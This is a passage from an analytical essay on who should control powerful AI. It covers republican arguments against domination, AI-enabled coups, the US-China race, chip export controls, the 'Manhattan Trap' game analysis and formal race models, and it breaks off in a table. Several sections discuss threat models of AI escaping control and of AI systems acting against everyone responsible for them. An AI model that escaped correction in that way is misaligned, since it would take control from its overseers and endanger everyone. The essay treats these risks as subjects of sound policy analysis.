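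None of this proves that every holder would abuse unchecked power. An international board with strict rules, for example, might be quite likely to behave well. The claim about reliability is therefore strongest as a comparison between options. The risk of unchecked power is too high if there is a reasonable alternative in which someone can intervene. Whether such an alternative exists depends on the premise about dividing control.

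The republican tradition in political philosophy offers a moral argument that holds even if the ruler is kind. On this view, people are unfree if someone else can interfere in their lives at will, whether or not that person ever does, so a slave with a gentle master is still unfree. In *Bounding Superpowers* (2024), Daniel Deudney, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, and Devanshu Singh apply this tradition to superintelligence. They treat its control as a constitutional problem like the one republics face with their own governments, which must be strong enough to protect citizens without becoming their masters. Katzke (2025) cites their essay when discussing how a race to superintelligence could concentrate power, which Katzke lists as a danger alongside war and loss of control.

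The philosopher Robert Sparrow applies the same reasoning to AI that nobody controls. In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, he argues that a benevolent superintelligence would make people something like well-treated pets. People who controlled a superintelligence would put everyone else in much the same position. Rendall and colleagues note that another philosopher, Morgan Luck, has replied that domination by a friendly AI might not be so bad. The disagreement is partly about how much freedom is worth. A patient whose life depends on a cure from an unaccountable AI project might reasonably care more about the cure than about freedom.

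Nationalising a company's AI would not satisfy republican political theorists, because it could replace domination by a private party with domination by the state. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026) calls these "horizontal" and "vertical" domination. Making the state too weak to act would not help either. Republicans want state power constrained and dispersed but still able to prevent domination elsewhere in society, according to *The Republican Moment* (Blog of the APA, 2025). *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) argues that private companies already need some such restraint, because advertising and social media algorithms threaten people's freedom from unaccountable power.

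Dividing control of powerful AI may also not be enough to satisfy the moral argument, which its supporters sometimes overlook. Republican theorists care whether people can contest the decisions that affect them, and two holders of power may be no more answerable to those people than one. If the United States and China shared control of superintelligence, for example, people in Kenya would still live at the discretion of powers they could not influence.

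### Whether such power could last

Dictatorships have ended because the ruler died, the army mutinied, the people revolted, the money ran out or another country won a war. AI could make several of these less likely to end a dictatorship. Machines could keep enforcing a dead ruler's instructions, and surveillance could detect plans for a revolt before it started. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes the stronger claim that the first holder of superintelligence could stop every other AI programme and make its dominance permanent. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the leader in AI, besides outgrowing everyone else, could buy up scarce minerals or the best sites for power generation before others recognised their value.

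A ruler could also make a set of values permanent. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives the hypothetical example of AI systems trained in the 1960s, with moral defects that many people of the time would not have recognised. Today's developers probably have moral blind spots too, and a single holder of powerful AI could make those blind spots permanent for everyone without wanting to oppress anyone.

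*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) is sceptical of arguments that go straight from concentration to permanent disempowerment without explaining how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. It is fair to ask for that explanation, because a dictatorship in one country would still face foreign governments that could isolate or defeat it, unless it had a deterrent. A permanent worldwide regime would need something like the decisive strategic advantage that Fearon doubts anyone could get over a nuclear power.

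The case for dividing control doesn't really depend on tyranny being permanent, since thirty years of it would be bad enough. The possibility that it would be permanent mainly affects when to act. If a country might not recover from a mistake, it has to build the checks while soldiers and officials can still refuse orders, rather than wait to see how automation goes.

### Whether dividing control would work

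In *The Enlightened Absolutists*, Hall bases his case for division on a long tradition going back to the Greek historian Polybius, who thought the Roman constitution was stable because consuls, senate and popular assemblies could each check the others. Hall argues that constitutions deter abuses of power. *AI-enabled coups* proposes remedies in the same spirit, and they are fairly modest, since a government could adopt them all without breaking up any company. They include rules against AI helping with a coup, audits for hidden loyalties, and access to the strongest systems for several institutions rather than one.

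One objection is that democracies already have such checks in their laws and elections. A president who cancels an election will face the courts, and a company chief who plots against the state will face the police. But courts rely on officials to carry out their rulings, and automation could remove those officials. Research cited in *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* also finds that democracies now decline less often through coups than through elected leaders weakening the checks on themselves step by step. In an ECPS interview, *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, Davidson says that democratic institutions may struggle to govern innovation at machine speed. Existing law is still the best place to start. For instance, a legislature could require government AI to refuse illegal orders, if it did so before the executive automated most of its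 work.

Another objection is that a careful monopolist, with no competitor close behind, could spend an extra year testing a model. That is a real advantage, but nobody could make the monopolist do so, and nobody outside would be in a good position to notice its mistakes. Even Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, which tentatively favours one joint project, lists concentration of power among the main reasons for hesitation.

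Economists have a more hopeful theory of monopoly, in which a ruler who expects to tax a village for decades wants it to prosper, whereas a passing bandit takes everything. *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* applies this theory to an AI that rules over people, and concludes that the AI's interest in what they produce would restrain it. The same could be true of a human ruler with powerful AI, but only while people produced something the ruler wanted. If AI did all the work, which is the situation that worries people most, the ruler would have no financial reason to look after them.

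Divided holders might also collude. Three companies could agree on terms, or together help a president stay in office. A conspiracy is harder to run than a monopoly because any member can expose the rest, but the number of holders is a poor guide to how much harder. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* treats this as a "hitting-set" question, which means listing every route by which others could regain control, then finding the smallest group whose members could together block them all. Suppose that a court, a legislature and the army's commanders can each order the shutdown of a government AI system. A plotter has to win over at least three people if different people carry out each order, but only the data-centre operator if all three orders go to that operator. Three companies that rent machines from one cloud provider might therefore offer much less protection than they seem to.

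Armies provide some evidence about the effects of dividing power. Many rulers keep a second armed force to balance the first, and the political scientist Erica De Bruin has found that coups against these rulers succeed less often. She also found that creating a new force raised the risk of a coup attempt in the following year, presumably because officers resented the new rival. Dividing an existing monopoly over AI could provoke its holder in the same way, so preventing the monopoly from forming is probably safer.

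The hardest objection to answer is that shared control could be too slow. If an AI system were attacking hospitals, nobody would want to wait for several governments to vote. Lucas Assis, an independent researcher in Brazil, points to the Roman Republic, which could appoint a dictator in an emergency because its ordinary institutions were too slow. Each dictator had a specific task and a six-month limit, and for centuries they gave up the office. Then Sulla took it without a time limit, and Caesar took it for life. The lesson for AI may be to separate the power to stop a system from the power to direct it. Any one of several parties could switch the system off immediately, but using it against people would require them all to agree. The main drawback would be false alarms, which could do serious harm if the system ran hospitals or air defences.

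Dividing control of AI does not require giving everyone access to every capability. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (2026) argues for pluralism but accepts that nobody should give an unverified stranger the means to make a pathogen. Two further questions are whether more developers would mean more accidents and whether publishing model weights is a good remedy. On balance, the argument's final premise is plausible for checks within one country but much less certain for control divided between rival states.

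### A company, a democracy and a dictatorship

A company has few internal checks but also no police or army, so to seize power its chief would need either secrecy or a government that depended on the company. That dependence could develop without anyone planning it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* considers a government that comes to rely on advanced AI for critical operations, whose officials may then find it too risky to confront the supplier. A company's own promises about power therefore deserve close examination.

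OpenAI has made the most prominent versions of this argument. In *Our principles*, published in April, Altman (2026) describes two possible futures, one in which a handful of companies control superintelligence and one in which people hold power in a decentralised way. He prefers the second, promises to resist the consolidation of power, and writes that key decisions about AI should be settled by democratic processes, not by AI labs alone. In June, Altman and Pachocki (2026) also called, in *Built for broad benefit*, for an international organisation that could help the world slow frontier development when necessary.

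OpenAI has an obvious interest in wide access, because its stated goal of putting general AI "in the hands of as many people as possible" is also a plan to sell as many subscriptions as possible. Wide access divides the power to use AI, but OpenAI still builds and directs the models. *Our principles* also says the company may at times have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience", and it gives nobody outside OpenAI a veto over that choice. Rivalry plays a part too. In August Altman warned that people frightened of losing control of AI might give up too much liberty for safety. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) presents this as a swipe at Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who favours more government regulation.

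OpenAI could still be right even though it has an interest in the outcome. Its call for an international body is better evidence of sincerity than its promise of wide access, because such a body could restrain OpenAI itself, but the call places no burden on the company until somebody sets the body up. Outsiders could learn more from whether OpenAI accepts binding inspection or lets others halt a training run.

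The argument is most practical in a democracy, because courts, legislatures and a free press already exist there and could gain new powers over AI. But those institutions could continue to exist and still lose their importance. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes a future in which elections continue and voters grow richer and choose whoever offers them the most, while a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment and shapes what people believe. Checks designed to stop a coup would not prevent this, because it involves no order that soldiers could refuse. Citizens would also need to know who instructs the main AI systems and have some way to change the instructions.

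*Liberty by Design* urges the United States to automate its government and military while strengthening oversight, on the grounds that regulation alone would cede the race to China. The Bulletin essay argues that centralisation would be a mistake even as a way of competing, because China's system is already built for it, whereas an authoritarian government cannot copy a plural society without losing control. The argument may hold for innovation over many years, but it is less convincing for a short race, which the side with the most compute in one place might win.

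A dictatorship already has an unchecked ruler, and AI would make that ruler more secure. *Democracy Dies in Data Centers* describes how AI could isolate, distract, impoverish and monitor citizens, making it harder for them to organise against the government. Some of the ruler's colleagues would also have reason to object. A Chinese leader with a loyal automated army would no longer need the generals or the rest of the Politburo, so they might insist on sharing command of it. Shared command could protect them from a purge without giving ordinary citizens any say.

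Nobody outside China's leadership could force it to share control of AI more widely. Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party, and no opposition party can win an election and change the rules. An American law that divided control of AI would bind the US government and OpenAI but not the Chinese government.

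## The argument that a rival state in the lead would be worse

Many people who fear what their own government could do with powerful AI still want that government to have it before a rival does. They argue that somebody will build AGI and then superintelligence, that whoever is first will gain a great deal of power over everyone else, and that the Chinese government would use that power worse than the American government would. Speeding up would improve the United States' chances of being first but make a serious accident more likely. They think a Chinese lead would be bad enough to justify the extra danger.

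People who make this argument conclude that the United States should race, which means developing AI faster, or with less care, than it would without a competitor. Wanting to stay ahead of China in technology generally is a milder position. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) calls it the dominant view in American politics and points out that a country can hold it without rushing towards superintelligence.

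### The case for winning

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the most forceful case for this view in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series. Katzke and Futerman quote his prediction that those who have superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't". He also feared that a dictatorship could use superintelligence to make totalitarian rule last.

He also thought a healthy lead would help with safety, because the United States could "cash in" part of it by spending extra time on alignment, the work of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend. A company two years ahead of its rival can stop for six months to fix a dangerous fault and stay in front, but a company only two months ahead would lose its place. The lead would also put Washington in a strong position to oversee an international safety regime. If he is right, even people who fear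 accidents more than they fear China have a reason to want the United States to lead.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, drew on this idea when it recommended in November 2024 that Congress fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Manhattan Project was the secret wartime program that built the first atomic bombs.

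Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a more diplomatic plan in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). A coalition of democracies would secure the chip supply chain, build quickly and keep advanced chips from their adversaries. It would use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and share AI's benefits with countries that supported it. He hoped that more and more countries would join, until even hostile governments were better off accepting the same terms. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) adds that democracies should use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic opponents. He also opposes selling advanced chips to China, which he compared at Davos in January to selling nuclear technology to North Korea, according to the newsletter Parekh's *AI*. His argument may be right, but Anthropic would also gain commercially if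 its Chinese competitors had fewer chips.

The Trump administration has said much more about winning the AI race than about what it would use the lead for. It called its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race* and says it is pursuing "global AI dominance". In September 2026 Trump declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues, who collect these statements, find little sign that the administration cares whether superintelligence would be aligned, and they note that it cites the danger of losing ground to competitors as a reason against regulation. This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's argument, because a lead gives more time for safety work only if the leader is willing to use it that way.

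People who think China would use a lead worse than the United States usually argue that an American president faces checks that China's leaders do not. Katzke and Futerman, who oppose racing, agree that a world dominated by the United States would be preferable to one dominated by China or Russia, provided the United States stays liberal and democratic. That condition might not hold, because superintelligence could free an American president from those checks. The fair comparison is between China and the United States as it would be after winning, and nobody knows how much of the American constitution would still work then.

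### Export controls and their present state

Chip export controls are Washington's main means of keeping the lead. A Chinese developer with fewer chips has to train smaller models or take longer to train them. It also can't run as many experiments or serve as many users. But controls cost American companies sales and give China a stronger reason to make its own chips.

Washington has recently loosened the controls and then tightened them again. After a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip, as Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) recounts. The new policy took effect in January 2026. Until then, officials presumed that they would refuse a licence for such a chip. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*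 (2026), they consider each application for the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips on its merits. The conditions are strict:

- Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to customers in the United States.
- The sales may not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from them.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they leave.
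- The buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

The bureau justified this relaxation by the need to maintain American technological superiority, which is also the usual justification for the controls themselves.

In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) found that more Chinese buyers had licences but that H200 deliveries were still negligible. Beijing was one of the obstacles, as it approved imports case by case. ByteDance and Tencent received their first H200s in August, and each was reportedly allowed up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, but in November it announced that it had stopped shipping them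 and had no plans to resume. It gave no reason, according to Reuters.

Chips also reach China without a licence. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis from the commercial research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. That is about four-fifths of the power that OpenAI's machines drew at the end of 2025. Part of the evidence is that China reports importing 75 times more Taiwanese server equipment, by value, than Taiwan reports sending there. Some of the gap comes from legitimate trade, because China records where goods were made while Taiwan records where it first ships them, and the category includes ordinary servers. But the servers that came through Indonesia and Malaysia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, and Nanos and colleagues think only servers with AI chips would cost that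 much. The estimate relies partly on private data that outsiders cannot check.

The US government has been closing some of these routes. In guidance from May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told exporters to keep seeking licences to supply advanced chips to companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent. The November rule on remote access then dealt with companies that rent chips abroad. But Nanos and colleagues say a Chinese company can still legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from China.

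Enforcement can also conflict with diplomacy. The Treasury secretary accused the Commerce Department of acting late against Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Trump suggested that the commerce secretary may have waited to avoid a "blow up" in relations with Beijing, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). A government that believed superintelligence would decide the fate of the world would be unlikely to sell its rival H200s or delay an investigation for the sake of a trade truce. The administration's conduct fits a contest for markets and general technological advantage better than an all-out race.

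### The argument as Beijing and Malaysia might see it

Chinese officials could make the same argument about the United States. They can read that Amodei hopes for an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed and left the United States without a military equal. Katzke and Futerman think such statements give Beijing clear reason to worry about its security. Chinese strategists want their country to remain able to hurt the United States despite being weaker, and a superintelligence that could disarm China would end that ability.

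If somebody is going to build superintelligence first, and if being first matters, both premises apply to China as much as to the United States. The two governments disagree about the premise that the rival would be worse, since each thinks this of the other. Their disagreement doesn't show that both are wrong, and a person in neither country might well decide that the American system is safer. But an American who makes this argument should not expect it to persuade anyone in Beijing.

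The weakest premise is that speeding up improves a state's chances of winning. It can do so only if the other side doesn't speed up too. If both double their pace, each has about the same chance of winning as before, but half as long to make its systems safe. Both governments also have reason to worry about accidents, whoever causes them, because an AI that escaped Chinese control would threaten Americans too.

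Third countries have even less reason to welcome a race. Malaysia, for example, has data centres that serve Chinese companies but no realistic chance of building superintelligence first. The November rule placed it among five countries with a "higher-than-normal risk" of diverting chips, according to ABC News. Nvidia has since reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and Nanos and colleagues add that banks have put loans for related projects on hold. Malaysians would also suffer from a war or a loss of control without having any say in whether to take the risk. They might be best off if neither superpower won, because they could then bargain with both.

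Other countries would judge differently. Many people in Taiwan would presumably think a Chinese lead was far worse than an American one. Amodei's offer to share the benefits could also attract governments that have no strong preference, though they would have to trust the coalition to keep its promise once it no longer needed them.

### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

American supporters of a race usually assume that China has already joined it. China's official plans are ambitious, but they emphasise adopting AI more than winning a race. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for new AI devices and software agents to reach more than 70% use by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. These targets are what one would expect from a government mainly interested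 in AI's effect on factories, hospitals and offices.

Rendall and colleagues conclude that China is not obviously talking or behaving as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, "at any rate in public". They also do not see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They draw on Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who has studied where the idea of an AI race came from and found that the story of a China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of these people probably believe it, while others may be exaggerating. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which stand to gain from lighter regulation and public support. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, for instance, wrote in August 2026 of the importance of actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

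The origin of a claim doesn't settle whether it is true, and there is some evidence on the other side. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and superintelligence was the ultimate goal. DeepSeek has long said it is pursuing AGI. But the companies' aims are not necessarily the state's. Beijing's limits on H200 imports are probably better evidence of the state's aims, because a government desperate to reach superintelligence first would want every good chip it could get. Beijing could still be planning a longer race with its own chips.

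A secret state programme is possible too. Katzke and Futerman think one would be hard to hide in its late stages, since foreign governments could watch its energy use, building work, supply chains and researchers. Those governments would have less to see in its early years.

On balance, the evidence suggests that China wants to be strong in AI and is not currently racing to superintelligence. That weakens the case for hurrying, but China could still overtake the United States if the United States stopped. This might take a while, since Chinese developers would have fewer American advances to copy.

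### Being overtaken, war and loss of control

Rendall and colleagues answer the case for winning with three dangers, the first of which is that the United States could lose. If American talk of a race persuades Beijing to start one, Washington will have created the competitor it feared, which may then overtake it. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that espionage could make any lead short-lived.

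A race could also lead to war. Governments would automate more of their armed forces, leaving people less time to think in a crisis, and a country that was falling behind might let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a partial precedent. AI is much harder to count than missiles or aircraft, so two governments could assess the same balance of power and both expect to win. An army might not discover that it had been hacked until it started fighting.

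It is less clear whether one government would attack another to stop its AI. Rendall and colleagues give several reasons for doubt: leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may not stop a determined rival, and it is hard to imagine anyone bombing a nuclear-armed country's data centres over apparently harmless research. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might take a similar risk if it could see its rival's AI rapidly improving itself. The United States and China could also fight over Taiwan.

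They consider loss of control potentially the worst of the three. Loss of control means that AI systems act against the intentions of everyone responsible for them and nobody can correct them anymore. Building powerful AI is faster without worrying about safety, so the most reckless competitor has an advantage. A race takes time and money away from safety research, encourages secrecy and makes it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together. Even cautious developers will sometimes disagree about what is safe, and the least cautious of them may decide the outcome for everyone.

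Nobody knows how likely people are to lose control of AI. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 40% thought there was at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043, which is a weaker claim than that people would lose control of it. Rendall and colleagues argue that ignoring the risk would be foolish when so much is at stake, though they do not claim that loss of control is probable. They also argue that governments can reduce the risk without trusting each other very far. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. It could share methods of aligning AI in the same way, since no state gains if its rival loses control of AI.

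### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that the reasons for racing are also reasons against it. They grant two assumptions behind the case for racing. One is that the first state with superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, enough to overcome even nuclear deterrents. The other is that governments understand this and care above all about their own survival.

If both are true, an American project to build superintelligence threatens China's existence, and China knows it. If Chinese spies can steal the results, the United States gains little lasting lead. If they can't, China has reason to attack before the project is finished. Katzke and Futerman see only three reasons China might not attack. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then it wouldn't be racing. The United States might keep its progress secret, but a project that large would be very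 hard to hide. Or China might expect to win, but that would require a race so close that neither side had time to spare for safety.

The military assumption also makes loss of control more dangerous, because an AI that could defeat any army would threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. AI would also have to improve extremely fast to give one country so large an advantage before others caught up, which would leave very little time to develop new ways of controlling it. If the makers did keep control, they would have the same overwhelming power over their fellow citizens as over China, so winning the race could end the democracy that the country entered it to protect. The physicist Max Tegmark similarly argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that Amodei's coalition strategy is against American security interests, whatever one thinks of its ethics.

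Katzke and Futerman reject the common description of the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. They call it a trust dilemma, in which each government would rather both held back than win alone, and races only if it expects the other to. In their illustration, each side gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

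With these numbers, holding back is the better choice if a government thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that the other will do the same. But this threshold depends heavily on the 10 points assigned to mutual restraint. If mutual restraint were worth only 3 points, the government would need to be more than 50% confident, and at 2.1 points, more than 90%. Katzke and Futerman say their analysis holds even if states only mildly prefer restraint. The situation would still be a trust dilemma, but governments would need far more trust to escape it.

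Supporters of racing have several answers. The simplest is to drop the first assumption. A lead could bring wealth and military strength without allowing the leader to disarm China, and then China would have much less reason to start a war over it. But by the same reasoning, a Chinese lead would be less terrible, so preventing it would justify less danger.

Supporters of this argument can also say that it holds even if China isn't racing now. China might recognise the importance of superintelligence later, and the United States would want to be far ahead by then. This seems a good reason to protect chips and model weights, but a weaker reason to cut corners on safety, because there is time to be careful while China isn't racing.

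Aschenbrenner answers that a lead makes caution possible. Rendall and colleagues reply that his plan works only if China refrains from attacking first, China then gives in to American pressure or is disarmed without unacceptable harm, and the American government actually wants a safety regime.

Katzke and Futerman give an example of why a state might build superintelligence even though it could be fatal, and the example also provides another answer to this argument. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If American leaders think Chinese dominance is as bad as human extinction, they will build, because a 10% risk is better than a 20% risk. The conclusion can change if they think extinction is worse. If China would also have a 10% chance of losing control,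 holding back carries a 2% risk of extinction and an 18% risk of Chinese dominance, and building is the better choice only if extinction is less than 2.25 times as bad as Chinese dominance. Most people would probably say it is much worse than that, because extinction, unlike foreign domination, leaves no chance of recovery.

### When racing stops being the better choice

A slightly fuller comparison, also with invented numbers, shows what else the decision depends on. Suppose an American official scores four outcomes:

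| Outcome | Invented score |
|---|---|
| The United States leads | 100 |
| The two countries share control | 80 |
| China leads | 30 |
| Loss of control | 0 |

If the United States races and nobody loses control, it has an 80% chance of leading and China has a 20% chance, which gives an average score of 86. If r is the chance that the race ends in loss of control, racing is worth 86 × (1 − r). r can also include the chance of a war as bad as loss of control.

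The official could instead seek an agreement to share control. If it holds, the chance of losing control is only 5% and the result is worth 76. If it collapses, the United States has wasted time. The race resumes with the same danger as before, but the American chance of leading has fallen to 50%, so the result is worth 65 × (1 − r). The last column gives the chance of holding that an agreement needs in order to be the better choice:

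| Chance that a race ends in loss of control | Value of racing | Value if an agreement collapses | Chance of holding needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 77.4 | 58.5 | Racing is better even if it is certain to hold |
| 20% | 68.8 | 52.0 | 70% |
| 30% | 60.2 | 45.5 | 48% |
| 40% | 51.6 | 39.0 | 34% |

If the risk is below about 12%, racing is the better choice however reliable the agreement is. As the risk rises above that, an agreement becomes worth trying even when it is less likely to hold. If the official scores shared control at 60 instead of 80, because sharing power with Beijing seems nearly as bad as good, the threshold rises to about 34%.

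Fearing a Chinese lead more has little effect on how likely the agreement must be to hold. If a Chinese lead scores 0, as bad as loss of control, and the risk is 20%, the agreement needs a 67% chance of holding instead of 70%. The effect is small because racing also carries a one in five chance of a Chinese lead, which a successful agreement would avoid.

The official may also have an option that requires no agreement. Suppose more testing would cut the risk of losing control from 20% to 10% but let China gain some ground. The extra testing would be worth doing as long as America's chance of leading stayed above about 66%. On these numbers, it makes sense to follow Aschenbrenner's idea of using part of a lead to improve safety rather than race at full speed.

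The calculation looks very different for China, which starts from behind. If a Chinese official uses the same scores with the countries reversed, and assumes a 20% chance of winning and a 20% risk of losing control, racing is worth only 35. Even if a failed agreement would cut China's chance of winning to 10%, the official should still try an agreement with just a 12% chance of holding. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue more generally that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. On these numbers, the country that is behind would want a moratorium first, and the leader would be harder to persuade the safer its lead appeared.

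## Whether several competing developers are safer than one

Dividing control of AI among several developers could make tyranny less likely but accidents more likely. A would-be dictator would find it harder to take control of five developers than one, but five developers racing one another may each take risks that a developer without rivals would avoid. Researchers have formally modeled the accident risk, while the claim about tyranny still rests mostly on informal argument.

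### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

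A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whichever team causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for hostility. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The number µ measures how much ability matters compared with recklessness. A team that gives up all its precautions gains one point. If µ is 0.5, the weakest team can beat the strongest by skipping precautions while the strongest is careful. If µ is 10, recklessness rarely decides the race.

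The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing its safety level while the others kept theirs. It depends on what the teams know:

- If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all of them choose s = µ/(en).
- If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses s = x/(e(n − 1) + 1).
- If every team knows every capability, the most capable team wins, and its safety is its lead over the second team divided by e.

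Whenever a formula gives more than 1, the team takes every precaution.

The case without information shows most clearly why extra teams are dangerous. Suppose one of n teams cuts its safety by a small amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. But if it wins, which happens one time in n, the chance of disaster is higher by ε. The team keeps cutting until the expected gain equals the expected loss, so se/µ = 1/n. With more teams, each one wins less often and so expects to lose less from its own recklessness, while the gain from cutting safety stays the same.

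With µ = 2 and e = 1, the chances of disaster are:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

In the first row, two teams choose s = 2/2, which is complete safety, and five choose s = 2/5. In the second row, the better of two teams has an average capability of 1.33 and sets its safety level at half of that, or 0.67. The best of five teams has a higher average capability, 1.67, but sets its safety level at only a fifth of that, or 0.33. When everyone's capability is known, the leader's average lead over the second team shrinks from 0.67 with two teams to 0.33 with five, so the leader is under more pressure to cut safety.

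### When teams, hostility and knowledge raise the risk

More hostility never makes the race safer in this model. It raises the risk unless every team is taking full precautions anyway.

More teams always raise the risk when everyone's capability is public. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, more teams raise the risk once n is greater than µ/e. More teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability, because weak teams then take the most risks and the best of many teams is seldom weak. With hostility e = 0.5 and µ = 4, the risk is 4.7% for two teams and 4.0% for five. At that level of hostility, five teams are safer than two only if µ is above about 3.8, where the risk is already down to about 5%. If hostility is below about 0.14, the formulas imply that three teams are safer than two at any µ. In a hostile race where taking risks greatly helps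 a team win, though, fewer teams are safer in the model.

The race is no more dangerous when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, than when they know more. At maximum hostility, knowing everyone's capability is at least as dangerous as knowing only one's own, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions. With milder hostility, knowing everyone's capability can be safer, since a team that sees it is far behind may stop competing. For two teams with hostility e = 0.5, it is safer than knowing only one's own until µ reaches about 1.7.

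The model assumes that teams choose their level of safety only once, that only the winner can cause a disaster, and that nobody outside can inspect or stop a team. In the model, a team with no rivals has no reason to skimp on safety, but a real monopolist might be overconfident, incompetent or in a hurry to make money. The model also counts any AI that works as a success, even if its owner uses it to rule everyone else. It can therefore show how competition causes accidents, but not that a monopoly would be better overall.

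### Luck, and the loser's precautions

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. The number m measures how decisive a lead is. A state whose score is 0.1 higher wins 52% of the time when m is 1 and 99% of the time when m is 50. More luck usually makes the race safer, because giving up safety does less to improve a state's chance of winning.

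It also changes the result about knowledge. In their main example, where hostility is 0.9, public information is more dangerous than private information only if m is above about 6. Below that, public information is safer, because weak states learn that they are weak and stop taking chances. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of a huge missile force, and the US Air Force believed the Soviets were far ahead. The United States hurried to catch up, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four. Reliable information might have prevented some of that haste.

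They also consider races in which either the winner or the loser can cause a disaster. This seems closer to AI, since a company in second place could lose control of its model as easily as the leader could. Both sides then take fewer precautions, because each side's precautions partly benefit its rival.

In another model, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that is behind waits to use a risky technology until it has caught up, provided its rivals are only moderately hostile or it is not very capable. People may be less patient than the model predicts. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind made them more likely to choose unsafe development. A laboratory game is weak evidence of how a government or a company with a board would behave, but the result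 suggests that a close follower may be the most dangerous competitor.

### How much the number of companies matters

Newer models deal with companies. In Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts some of those resources from safety to speed. If the market is large enough, firms race even when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. The Harris School of Public Policy (2026) explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it joined the race, so the firm may as well try to win.

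Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts numbers on a similar race. Each company decides how much of its compute to spend on making its models more capable. Arriving early improves its chance of a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company ruins them all. The model covers the period from AI that can automate the engineering of AI to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. With three companies racing, this takes 18 months and ends in catastrophe 75% of the time. Gan took those two figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they are assumptions rather than findings. The comparisons are more useful:

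| Arrangement | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
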